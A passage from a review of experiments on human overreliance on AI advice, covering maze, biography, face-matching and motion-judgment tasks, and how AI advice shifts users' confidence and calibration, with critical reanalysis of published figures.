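Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, which reports five experiments with 731 online participants in total. Participants had to find which of a maze's four possible exits the path led to. Easy mazes measured 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. A simulated agent suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In pilot tests, people were right 83.5% of the time across all difficulty levels.

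The first experiment had 340 participants. Half of them did 30 easy and medium mazes, and the agent was wrong on six. The other half did only 15 mazes, because theirs were hard and took longer. Within each half, some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the agent's path highlighted on the maze. When the agent was wrong, this path went through a wall, so these participants could check the suggestion by looking for a crossing instead of solving the maze. In both halves, participants received no feedback during the main test and never learned how accurate the agent was.

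The table covers the main comparisons from this experiment and two later ones. The odds ratios are calculated from the published coefficients, which appear to be log-odds. A ratio above 1 means people followed wrong suggestions more often.

| Comparison | Mazes | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium mazes instead of easy ones, without explanations | Easy and medium | 53 | 13 to 240 |
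| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | Easy | 0.8 | 0.1 to 5.4 |
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | Medium | 0.4 | 0.1 to 1.4 |
| Highlighted path instead of no explanation | Hard | 0.18 | 0.06 to 0.41 |
| Written directions instead of highlighted path | Medium | 5.1 | 1.7 to 16 |
| Written directions instead of highlighted path | Hard | 5.1 | 2.0 to 13 |
| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent | Hard | 0.39 | 0.23 to 0.66 |

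Without explanations, people followed wrong suggestions far more often on medium mazes than on easy ones, and most often on hard ones. With an odds ratio of 53, a person who followed 2% of wrong suggestions would go on to follow about 52%, although the average across all participants may have risen less.

Participants did not record an initial decision, so some of this increase may come from people making their own mistakes and matching the agent by chance. A person who ignores the agent and picks one of the three wrong exits will match the agent's wrong exit about a third of the time. If people working alone were right on every easy maze but only 60% of hard ones, they would seem to overrely on the agent in 0% of the easy mazes and 13% of the hard ones, even if they never looked at its advice.

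Highlighting the path reduced overreliance on hard mazes, where it cut the odds of following a wrong suggestion by more than 80%, but it had no clear effect on easy or medium ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues reason that the highlighted path saves a lot of work on a large maze and very little on a small one.

The difference between medium and hard mazes is uncertain, because the estimate for medium mazes also suggests a reduction in overreliance and its interval overlaps with the one for hard mazes. The second experiment also suggests that highlighting helped on medium mazes. It tested written directions in place of the highlighted path, such as "left, up, right", which participants had to trace through the maze one step at a time. At both difficulty levels, overreliance was higher with written directions than with highlighting, and about the same as with no explanation.

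In a small exploratory experiment on hard mazes, the highlighted path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion. People evidently do not accept an answer they can see is wrong, but a real agent that could mark its own errors like this could also avoid making them. Vasconcelos told Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, in *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), that developers have few ways to produce explanations that are much easier to check than the task is to do.

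### Paying people to check

The fourth experiment is the best evidence that some participants could have found the AI's errors but did not look hard enough. All 114 participants worked on hard mazes, for a bonus of 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the experiment and 50 cents in the other. They followed fewer wrong suggestions for the 50-cent bonus. A bonus does not make a maze easier to solve, so they must have been able to reject some of the wrong suggestions they followed for 1 cent.

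By a rough calculation, participants had little financial reason to check the agent's advice for the lower bonus. If the agent is right 80% of the time, a check that always finds the right exit earns an extra bonus in one maze out of five. That averages 0.2 cents per maze with the low bonus and 10 cents with the high one. Participants earned a base payment of 4 dollars for about 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. At that rate, a check was worth less than a second of their time for the low bonus and half a minute for the high one. In the first experiment, which paid no bonus, participants lost no money by following wrong advice. However, some enjoyed the mazes, and others may have wanted to do well for its own sake.

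In the fifth experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how much participants valued an explanation. The 76 participants could work with the suggestion alone for 100 credits or add an explanation for a lower reward. The experimenters adjusted the lower reward after each choice to find the amount at which a participant had no preference between the two options. Participants gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. This is consistent with the idea that people value explanations for the effort they save.

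It is less certain how well the account applies outside mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues first registered two similar studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text, with one paragraph in the easy condition and five in the hard one. They stopped the studies early because the effect did not seem large, and they do not report the results. They think the hard condition was too easy, since many participants said they had skimmed the text for key words. This explanation is plausible and would fit the account, but the researchers still chose mazes after another task had failed to produce the expected effect.

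### When more effort does not settle the answer

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found almost the opposite pattern for explanations. Their 200 participants read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options. A hard biography took no more effort to read than an easy one, but more than one profession seemed to fit. The researchers calculated difficulty from the answers people gave without AI:

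difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

Here a is the share of people who chose the most popular answer. With five options, the lowest possible value of a is 0.2, which gives a difficulty of 1. The agent was wrong on 14 biographies. Their difficulty ranged from 0.1, where about 92% of people had chosen the same profession, to 0.66, where about 47% had.

Each participant saw wrong recommendations for five of these biographies, mixed with 14 right ones. They agreed with wrong recommendations much more often on hard biographies. The published coefficients imply that each rise of 0.1 in difficulty increased the odds of agreement by about half when participants saw no explanations and nearly doubled them when they did. The explanations, which highlighted the words that had most influenced the agent, reduced overreliance on easy biographies. This benefit disappeared as difficulty rose, and explanations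 may have increased overreliance on the hardest biographies.

The result is tentative. The difference between easy and hard biographies in how explanations affected agreement was barely statistically significant (p = 0.039), and the difference in how they affected accuracy was not significant (p = 0.118). As in the mazes, participants saw the advice before answering. Even without advice, people may choose the agent's wrong answer more often when several answers seem plausible.

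Zhang and colleagues suggest that people could use the explanations on easy biographies because they already had a good idea of the answer, whereas on hard ones they had nothing to check the agent against. Users can check an answer by following a highlighted path through a maze, but they can't tell from a highlighted word such as "research" whether someone is a professor or a psychologist. The two studies are therefore compatible. Explanations can reduce overreliance on a hard task if they make errors visible, but this may not be possible when the evidence is ambiguous.

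The experiment in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* also fits this distinction. Its 210 participants corrected spelling and grammar, where a reader can often check a suggestion against a known rule. Both full and partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions, but full explanations reduced it more.

### Right and wrong advice on difficult images

In *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025) asked 320 participants to each judge whether 30 pairs of photographs showed the same person. They recorded each first answer ("no", "probably not", "probably yes" or "yes") and any change the participant made after seeing the agent's suggestion. They chose the hard pairs from those that people in a pilot study had been most unsure about. Without advice, people were right on 67% of the normal pairs and 57% of the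 hard ones.

Some participants worked with an agent that was right 95% of the time and others with one that was right 5% of the time. The second agent shows how people respond when nearly all the advice is wrong, though nobody would use it in practice.

| Pairs | Agent's accuracy | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95% | 71% | 80% | +9 |
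| Normal | 5% | 64% | 61% | −3 |
| Hard | 95% | 58% | 65% | +7 |
| Hard | 5% | 54% | 38% | −16 |

These changes are easier to compare as shares of the answers that could have improved or worsened. On normal pairs, the good agent's advice reduced the number of participants' initial errors by about 31% (9 / 29), while the bad agent's advice reduced the number of initially right answers by only about 5% (3 / 64). On hard pairs, the good agent's advice reduced errors by 17% (7 / 42), but the bad agent's advice reduced right answers by 30% (16 / 54). Participants therefore seem to have distinguished right advice from wrong on normal pairs but not on hard ones.

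A survey at the end of the experiment supports this reading. Participants who judged normal pairs found the more accurate agents more useful, but those who judged hard pairs rated accurate and inaccurate agents about equally useful. People may also be more forgiving of errors on hard items. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies, by Papenmeier and colleagues and by Raux and Dreyfuss, in which people thought an AI was less accurate if its errors were on easy items.

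However, each row of the table comes from only 20 people, and results with a third agent, which was right 50% of the time, do not fit the pattern. If people had corrected wrong answers and given up right ones at the rates above, its advice would have raised accuracy by about 3 points on normal pairs and lowered it by about 4 on hard ones. Instead, accuracy fell by 3 points on normal pairs and rose by 1 on hard ones. The large drop on hard pairs with the bad agent is probably real, but the exact rates are unreliable.

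People resisted most of the wrong advice in *Perceptual judgments are resistant to the advisor's perceived level of trustworthiness*, by Mathias Van der Biest and colleagues. The 199 participants judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right, while an animated face told them which answer to choose. On easy trials, where the advice was always right, participants agreed with it 98.4% of the time. On hard trials, they agreed with 78.8% of the right advice and 38.8% of the wrong advice.

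The study cannot show whether difficulty increased overreliance, because there was no wrong advice on easy trials. On hard trials, participants were right 79% of the time when the advice was right and 61% when it was wrong. The two sets of trials were equally difficult, so the advice must have affected accuracy. If right advice helped as much as wrong advice hurt, participants would have been right about 70% of the time without advice. The advice was right on 78% of hard trials, and participants were right on about 75%. Always following the advice would have raised their accuracy to 78%, even though it would have meant following all the wrong advice.

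### When following wrong advice is sensible

Three sets of experiments by Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, show the same conflict between overreliance and accuracy more clearly. Students worked with an algorithm that was right 70% of the time on both easy and hard items, and they knew this figure. Most were much more accurate than the algorithm on easy items and less accurate on hard ones, so the best strategy was to ignore it on easy items and follow it on every hard one.

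In the first set, the advice appeared automatically. One group of 55 students looked for cancer in mammograms, and another of 32 judged the direction of moving dots. On easy items, wrong advice did no visible harm overall, and accuracy was 2 to 3 points higher with advice than without. On hard items, accuracy with advice was 13 points higher for mammograms and 4 points higher for dots. But students with advice were right on only about 60% of the hard items, when they could have reached 70% by following the advice every time.

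In the second experiment, 162 students judged moving dots and could ask for a recommendation, which took one second to load.

| | Easy dots | Hard dots |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for a recommendation | 8% | 30% or 40%, depending on training |
| Accuracy when they did not ask | 95% | 59% |
| Accuracy when they asked | 83% | 67% |

Students were good at choosing when to ask for advice. They were less accurate on easy items after asking, but this does not prove that the advice was harmful, because they may have asked about the easy items they found most confusing.

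Once students had asked for advice, they accepted nearly all the right recommendations on easy items and fewer of the wrong ones. On hard items, every group accepted at least 83% of recommendations on average, whether these were right or wrong. Following the algorithm was sensible because it was 70% accurate, while students were right on only about 53% of the hard dots when they practised alone. The usual measure would still count this as extreme overreliance.

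The students asked for advice too rarely. In the third experiment, Liang and colleagues told some of the 65 students that they would do best to use the algorithm on hard items. These students asked for advice on 56% of the hard items, compared with 47% for those who weren't told, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups remained below 70% accuracy on hard items. Liang and colleagues suggest that some students wanted to practise, or were testing whether the algorithm was as accurate as the experimenters had said.

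### Deference or failure to check

When users often follow wrong advice on hard items, they may be failing to check it or sensibly deferring to it. It counts as a failure to check only if the user could have found the error with effort worth making.

Following wrong advice may not reduce accuracy. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 items on which an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 items the model got right. On the 76 it got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance. Participants adopted the model's wrong answers more often than not, which the paper treats as overreliance. But accuracy on these items did not fall, so many of the people who adopted a wrong answer would probably have given another wrong answer without help.

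*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), a simulation without human participants, also separates how often users follow wrong advice from how much it harms them. On hard tasks, simulated users overrelied more on a poor agent than on a good one (0.280 against 0.119). Their regret, which measures the harm from their errors, was still lower with the poor agent (0.167 against 0.441), partly because they would also have done badly alone. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but real users also face the problem of having no good alternative to the advice.

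Sensible deference explains the dot experiments best. Students knew the algorithm was better than they were on hard items, and they would have gained by following it more. Failure to check explains part of the overreliance in the mazes, since a larger bonus reduced it. The hard face pairs fit neither explanation well. Participants gave up many right answers to follow an agent that was almost always wrong, so deferring to it was a mistake, but there is no evidence that looking at the photographs for longer would have prevented this.

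Whether a check is worth the effort also depends on who would be harmed by a mistake. An online worker who accepts a wrong exit may lose a cent but saves a minute of searching. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis also saves time, but most of the harm falls on the patient. Accepting the diagnosis without checking it may therefore be reasonable given the pressure of work but still wrong for the patient.

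### What users report and what professionals do

In *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), a small pilot study, participants who had used ChatGPT on a problem usually thought its answer was correct, but on every problem fewer said they could prove it. This is consistent with people accepting answers they cannot verify, though the researchers did not test whether participants who said they could prove an answer were able to, or had tried.

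Self-reports can also miss large changes in behaviour. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how much they had thought about the agent's wrong recommendations. The 91 people who answered gave similar ratings for easy and hard biographies, although participants in the experiment had agreed with wrong recommendations far more often on the hard ones. People may not notice how much a recommendation influenced them, or may not remember it accurately.

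Most of these experiments used students or online workers, and professionals may behave differently. Raees and Papangelis report that people without expertise tend to rely too heavily on AI advice, especially on complex tasks. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, an article in Communications of the ACM, describes research led by Susanne Gaube in which highly experienced users sometimes made the opposite mistake and distrusted AI too much. But experts have good reason to follow AI advice less when they find a case easier than novices do, so a low acceptance rate is not in itself a mistake.

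Professionals may also lack the time to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians said they could not study an explanation for each patient and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. They could then decide once whether to trust the tool, which would take much less effort than checking every recommendation. But the tool's average accuracy would be a poor guide to its accuracy on difficult cases, where clinicians are most likely to need its help.

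## What advice does to users' confidence in themselves

People who doubt their own answer are more likely to switch after advice, but the advice can also change how much they trust themselves. Suppose someone is 65% sure that a mole is cancerous, and an AI agent judges it harmless. The disagreement may lower their confidence in their initial answer to 40%. If they switch, they are then 60% sure of their final answer. They may also start to think they are bad at judging moles, which would affect how they assess the next one.

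After receiving an AI's advice, a user can lose much of their confidence in their initial answer yet be almost as sure of their final answer as they were of the first. Their confidence in their own ability may have fallen or stayed the same. A single confidence rating after the advice cannot separate these effects.

### After agreement and disagreement

Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, asked 50 people with no training in diagnosing skin cancer to judge whether 15 images of skin marks showed cancer. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 at both their initial and final decisions. They were right 53% of the time before advice, and the AI agent was right on 12 of the 15 images. The table gives case numbers and accuracy calculated from the published counts.

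| What happened | Cases | Final answer right | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent agreed and the user kept the answer | 369 | 83% | +14 |
| The agent disagreed and the user switched | 200 | 77% | −2 |
| The agent disagreed and the user kept the answer | 175 | 23% | A larger fall than after switching |

Participants had good reason to become more confident when the agent agreed with them, since the answers they shared with it were usually right. But among participants who saw no information about the agent's uncertainty, confidence rose by 13 points after agreement even when their final answer was wrong.

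Users' confidence in themselves fell by 2.5 points when they saw the uncertainty as a frequency. For example, they might read that the agent would call 72 of 100 similar images harmless and be correct on 51 of them. This comparison rests on only 68 cases spread over four kinds of display. Showing frequencies also did not measurably reduce how often users switched to wrong advice.

The 2-point fall after switching is the difference between users' confidence in their initial answer and their confidence in the answer they switched to, so it can hide a large loss of confidence in the initial answer, as in the mole example.

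For people who kept their answer, both ratings refer to the same answer, so the change measures lost confidence in it. Cao and colleagues suggest that confidence fell further in this group because novices tend to trust outside advice more than themselves. A fall was justified, since only 23% of the answers this group kept were right. The group's average probably understates the effect of disagreement, because the people who lost the most confidence in their initial answer are likely to have switched.

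### Confidence in the final answer

Several experiments suggest that people are more confident in their answers when they have had help from an AI. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026), 342 students gave an initial answer to each of 24 reasoning and information tasks, then consulted ChatGPT or continued alone, and answered again. Between the first and second answers, average confidence rose by 8.9 points with ChatGPT and 1.5 points without it. It rose by 5.6 points among students who used ChatGPT but also had to write down their own reasons and consider the evidence for its answer.

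The published results contradict one another, however. ChatGPT recommended the right answer 66.3% of the time, students' final answers matched its recommendation 59% of the time, and they accepted 62.4% of its wrong recommendations. Accepted wrong recommendations therefore make up 21% of all answers, which leaves 38% that matched a right one. Even if students were right every time they rejected a wrong recommendation, that would add only 13%, so their accuracy could be at most about 51%, but Ren reports 72.4%. The confidence ratings are not part of this calculation, but the contradiction is a reason to be cautious about them too.

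In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) also found higher confidence with AI. Participants answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had given hidden instructions to provide either the right answer or the tempting one. In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, those with the chatbot consulted it on just over half the puzzles.

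At the end, participants who used the chatbot rated their overall confidence at 77.0%, compared with 65.3% for those who worked alone. They solved 71.0% of the puzzles when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. If the two settings were equally common, chatbot users averaged about 51%, which is 5 points higher than people working alone. Their confidence was 12 points higher.

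In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence in each answer separately. Confidence averaged 82.2% when the chatbot was available and 77.5% on a single puzzle without it. Participants solved 74% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was right and 38% of those on which it was wrong, but their confidence did not clearly differ between the two. Still, each extra 10 points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of being right.

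Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's answer as their own with little scrutiny. In the first experiment, participants who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 80% of the time. That rate fits the description but doesn't measure how much thought they gave the answer. Someone might read the chatbot's explanation carefully, miss the error and become more confident. In the third experiment, payment and feedback after each puzzle raised the share of wrong answers that participants rejected from 20% to 42%, so some of them could find errors when they had a reason to look.

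People may also overestimate their score on a whole test. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues with 246 people and problems in the style of the entrance test for American law schools. Participants who worked with a language model scored about 3 points higher than the comparison score for unaided work, but overestimated their own score by about 4 points.

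### When the AI replaces "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports the largest rise in confidence. Across five experiments, the experimenters asked a total of 3,132 people six hard questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. The experimenters chose details that rarely appear in online text so that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always be wrong.

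In Study 1a, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult an AI model declined 6%. The model sometimes failed to respond, so Study 1b used wrong answers that the model had generated earlier. In that study, participants without AI declined 44% of the questions, and those with AI declined 3%.

Participants in Study 2 also rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after every question. Among those with no money at stake, people without AI had an average confidence of 29.6 and answered 28% of questions correctly, while people with AI had an average confidence of 75.9 and answered 10% correctly. People working alone were therefore about as confident as they were accurate, but those with AI were far too confident.

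Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. However, participants did not know that the experimenters had chosen questions to make the AI fail. Someone who expects an AI to be right three times out of four could reasonably follow its advice and report a confidence of 75. That rating would reflect trust in the AI, without any change in how much the person thinks they know about films.

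Some participants who could have answered correctly on their own did not do so when they had the AI's advice. The share of right answers fell by almost two thirds, but it would have stayed the same if the AI had only led participants to replace "I don't know" with wrong answers. The experiments did not record initial decisions, so it is unknown which participants abandoned a right answer or how confident they had been in it.

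In Studies 2 to 4, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received nothing for declining. In Study 3, they also saw a reminder of these stakes with every question. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically. Each table cell gives the result without stakes, then with them.

| Study | Access to AI | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
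|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 17% → 21% | 28% → 33% |
| 2 | On request | 1% → 2% | 10% → 17% |
| 3 | None | 32% → 41% | 28% → 27% |
| 3 | On request | 2% → 8% | 11% → 16% |
| 4 | None | 35% → 39% | 27% → 27% |
| 4 | Automatic | 1% → 7% | 7% → 14% |

Stakes improved accuracy with AI in all three studies, but participants with AI still declined far less often than those without it. Stakes did not clearly change how often people declined in Study 2, but led them to decline more often in Study 3, both with and without AI. Participants also asked for the AI's answer less often when money was at stake, for an average of 4.93 questions rather than 5.44 in Study 2 and 4.53 rather than 5.27 in Study 3.

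Under these rules, people lose nothing by declining a question and should answer only when they are more than 50% sure. In Study 2, participants with stakes and AI advice got 17% of the questions right, declined 2% and got the other 81% wrong, losing an average of 6.4 cents per question. Those without AI advice lost an average of 1.3 cents.

The stakes did not correct the inflated confidence. Average confidence with AI was 73.5 when there were stakes and 75.9 when there were none, a difference that could be due to chance. With stakes, participants apparently became somewhat more cautious about asking for and following advice but stayed about as sure of their final answers.

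The figures are not estimates of how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. Several stronger models that the experimenters tried were often right on the same questions, although all of them failed on the hardest one, which asked what vehicle a character drives. When the advice is usually right, people may also decline less often and become more confident, but both changes could be justified.

### Self-confidence on the next decision

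High confidence in a final answer does not necessarily affect how people judge the next item before they see advice. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested for this effect with 270 participants, who predicted whether people earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an agent and another 40 alone, and rated their confidence in each from 51% to 100%. The agent was right 80% of the time, and its stated confidence averaged 80.4%.

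In the middle stage, participants gave their own prediction and confidence before they saw the agent's answer, so any change in these ratings came from what they had seen on earlier items. For each stage, Li and colleagues measured the gap between a participant's average self-confidence and the agent's average confidence.

The gap between participants' confidence and the agent's was 0.42 standard deviations smaller in the middle stage than in the first. In the last stage, when participants no longer had the agent, the gap was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than in the first. It shrank whether the agent advised participants, acted as an equal partner or made the decision while they watched. When the agent was an adviser, participants' confidence differed from the agent's by an average of 7.9 points for their initial decisions and 3.0 points for their final ones, so the agent influenced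 final answers more strongly.

Half the participants learned after each prediction whether they had been right. In the middle stage, their self-confidence moved 0.32 standard deviations towards the agent's, compared with 0.53 for those without feedback. In the last stage, the remaining shift was 0.18 with feedback, which was not statistically significant, and 0.41 without it. Participants were right only 64% of the time on their own, so feedback gave most of them a reason not to become as confident as the agent.

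These results suggest that people partly adopt the agent's confidence as their own, but they do not prove it. Every agent had the same average confidence, and no group made all 120 predictions without an agent. Most participants began below 80%, so if practice alone made them more confident, their confidence would also have moved towards the agent's.

Li and colleagues point out that some participants who began above the agent's level became less confident, which practice would not explain. But people who give unusually high ratings in one stage tend to give lower ones in the next, even if nothing has influenced them. Koch cites the experiment as part of the evidence that confidence transfer is a robust mechanism, but this design doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A better test would assign people at random to agents that state high or low confidence.

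### How the shift affects calibration

When users' confidence shifts towards the agent's, they can become better or worse calibrated, even if the agent's confidence is accurate. If an agent is 80% confident and right 80% of the time, its confidence is a useful guide to its own accuracy, but not to the user's. In the examples below, the agent's average confidence is assumed to be 80% and the user's accuracy does not change. The last column gives the number of participants of each kind in the middle stage.

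| User | Accuracy | Self-confidence | Calibration | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident and surer than the agent | 64% | 90% → 86% | Better | 25 |
| Overconfident but less sure than the agent | 64% | 70% → 74% | Worse | 201 |
| Underconfident but surer than the agent | 90% | 85% → 82% | Worse | 0 |
| Underconfident and less sure than the agent | 75% | 65% → 69% | Better | 44 |

An underconfident user who is less sure than the agent benefits from moving towards the agent's confidence, but only up to a point. If the confidence of the user in the last row kept rising to 79%, they would become overconfident. About three quarters of the participants were already overconfident but less sure than the agent, so moving towards the agent's confidence tended to make their calibration worse.

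Li and colleagues measured calibration by sorting each participant's predictions into four groups by stated confidence. They compared average confidence with accuracy in each group, and gave larger groups more weight:

calibration error = sum of (share of predictions in the group × gap between confidence and accuracy)

Suppose a participant makes 40 predictions. On 30 of them, their confidence averages 70% and they get 60% right. On the other 10, their confidence averages 90% and they get 70% right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 20 points. Weighted by each group's share of the predictions, they give a calibration error of 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 20 = 12.5 points.

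Among the 90 participants whom the agent advised, those with larger calibration errors more often kept a wrong answer when the agent was right (a correlation of 0.34). They switched to wrong advice less often (−0.23), but their final accuracy was still lower (−0.22). Li and colleagues explain that most poorly calibrated participants were more confident in themselves, which made them less willing to switch at all. If so, an agent that states high confidence may persuade users on one item but make them more reluctant to take its advice on later ones. These correlations do not show that this happens, because people who were already overconfident would produce the same pattern.

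### Advice without a stated confidence

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, studied text advice with no confidence figure. Participants planned four events, such as a dinner party or a camping trip. Before and after each one, they rated their confidence in planning it themselves and in the AI's information.

In the first study, 200 participants could choose whether to see the advice. Self-confidence rose more among those who declined it. They may have found the task easier than they had expected, so this result does not show that refusing advice makes people more confident.

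The second study avoided this problem by randomly assigning 300 participants to plan the second and third events with or without advice. The results do not show that advice increased self-confidence overall, although Colombatto and colleagues conclude that it did. For participants with average self-confidence beforehand, the estimated difference between the groups was almost zero (p = 0.999).

Participants' later confidence ratings followed their earlier ones less closely when they received advice. A participant who began one standard deviation more confident than another ended 0.79 standard deviations more confident without advice and 0.68 with it. Compared with people who worked alone, those with advice therefore ended slightly more confident if they had started low and slightly less confident if they had started high. The difference was about a tenth of a standard deviation for people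 who started one standard deviation from the average, and it was barely significant (p = 0.042).

All participants then planned the fourth event without advice. Their self-confidence beforehand was slightly lower than before the first event, but earlier advice made no difference to this fall (p = 0.997). This result may differ from the one for income predictions because the advice lacked a confidence figure, or because participants received advice for only two events, whereas Li and colleagues showed theirs 40 predictions and 40 confidence ratings.

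### Lasting belief in one's own ability

Bad advice may lower people's confidence in themselves if they learn that the resulting decisions were wrong. Li and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Chong and colleagues in which the agent became less accurate. This led to more mistakes in the joint decisions, and participants became less sure of themselves when they learned of those mistakes. They seem to have taken some of the agent's failures as evidence about their own ability.

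The shift in the income study lasted through another 40 predictions, but these were in the same session, which participants expected to take about half an hour. These experiments did not track self-confidence for weeks or months, so they do not establish that working with AI for a long time makes people lose confidence in themselves or become permanently overconfident.

A longer experiment suggests that ability can fall without people noticing. In Bastani and colleagues' study, summarised by Koch, 994 students practised mathematics over a school term. Those with an ordinary GPT-4 assistant did 48% better than the control group during practice but 17% worse on later tests without AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the students did not recognise this decline.

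If users' unaided accuracy falls while their self-confidence stays the same, they become more overconfident. They may then keep rejecting an agent's advice even after the agent has become more accurate than they are.

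## What helps people change their answers at the right times

A design that makes people switch to the AI's answer less often usually reduces overreliance but increases underreliance, and one that makes them switch more often usually does the opposite. To reduce both errors, a design must help people tell right advice from wrong, or lead them to switch more on items where the AI is better than they are and less on the others.

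### Correcting self-confidence

*Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of whether better-calibrated self-confidence leads to better use of advice. In the first study, participants predicted people's incomes, rated their confidence and then saw an AI's recommendation. The researchers counted an answer as overconfident if the person was wrong but highly confident, and as underconfident if the person was right but had little confidence. These mismatches were associated with more errors in the final decisions. Part of this link follows from the definition of overconfidence, because an overconfident answer starts out wrong and stays wrong unless the person switches.

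The second study, which involved no AI advice, compared three ways of correcting self-confidence: prompting participants to consider the opposite of their answer, having them treat the decision as a bet, and giving them feedback on their calibration. Considering the opposite and receiving feedback both brought confidence closer to accuracy than no intervention did, but participants found considering the opposite more mentally demanding and liked it less. Feedback also has some support from the income study by Li and colleagues, where participants' self-confidence drifted less towards the agent's confidence when they received it.

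When Ma and colleagues reintroduced the AI in a third study, calibration reduced underreliance and improved accuracy but did not reduce overreliance. This would be expected if most participants began overconfident. Calibration would then lower their confidence and make them more willing to switch, which would correct more mistakes but not protect them from wrong advice.

*The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) proposes moving a user's self-confidence to a chosen level, which need not match the user's accuracy. The 121 participants each read 20 short summaries of companies' earnings calls and predicted whether the share price would rise or fall. They answered on a slider from −100 (fall) to 100 (rise), and the distance from zero counted as their confidence. They then saw an AI's prediction and answered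 again. The table divides the cases where the participant and the AI disagreed into those above and below the median confidence level.

| | High self-confidence | Low self-confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the agent was right | 27.9% | 41.2% |
| Switched when the agent was wrong | 20.9% | 43.2% |

Participants with low confidence had less underreliance and more overreliance. They followed wrong advice about as often as right advice, showing no sign that they could tell the two apart. They switched 39.8% of the time when the screen gave the agent's accuracy as 51% and 44.9% when it gave 80%, which was not a significant difference. Confident participants responded more clearly to the stated accuracy, switching 16.0% of the time at 51% and 29.8% at 80%.

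Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that shaping self-confidence could improve the joint performance of people and AI by nearly 50%. That figure is a relative change in how often people switch, not a gain in accuracy. People accept right advice 48% more often when their confidence is low than when it is high, and they accept wrong advice 52% less often when their confidence is high than when it is low. To get both benefits in full, a system would have to lower users' confidence only when the agent is right and raise it only when the agent is wrong, but a system that could identify those cases could give the right answer instead.

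The study did not test an intervention either. It compared occasions when participants happened to be more or less confident, and its measure of switching exaggerates the difference between them. A participant who moves the slider 20 points towards the opposite prediction has switched if they started at 10, but not if they started at 80.

An analysis with separate confidence ratings avoids this problem. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had students solve visual puzzles with eight answer options and rate their confidence from 1 to 5 before seeing the AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, students switched to its answer 81.8% of the time at the lowest confidence rating and 35.9% at the highest. Each extra point of confidence lowered the odds of switching by about 42%. This exploratory analysis covered only 206 trials from 27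 people, but its results match those of the larger studies of confidence in individual answers.

A system that shapes self-confidence also needs a way to detect when to act. Takayanagi and colleagues trained models that used information about the participant and the text to predict whether confidence was above or below the median. The models were right only about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and a system could get the same information by asking the user. Neither method would show whether a confident person is too confident.

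Takayanagi and colleagues suggest changing the tone of the text to raise or lower confidence. Participants were more confident after reading summaries with more emotive wording, but the correlation was weak (0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation). One slider recorded both the prediction and the confidence, so a cheerful summary may just have persuaded participants that the price would rise. Changing the tone could therefore change people's answers as well as their confidence.

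### Why the same intervention can help and harm

When the agent is more accurate than the user, most disagreements come from the user's mistakes. Making all users more confident then prevents more switches to right answers than to wrong ones, unless confident users are also much better at spotting bad advice. At the switch rates in the stock study, higher confidence leads to fewer right answers once the agent is right in more than about 63% of disagreements.

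Lowering everyone's confidence has the opposite problem. Suppose an intervention made high-confidence people switch as often as low-confidence people do, whatever the item's difficulty. Suppose also that the agent is right 80% of the time on both items below, and that its errors are independent of the user's.

| | Easy for the user | Hard for the user |
|---|---|---|
| User right before advice | 95% | 60% |
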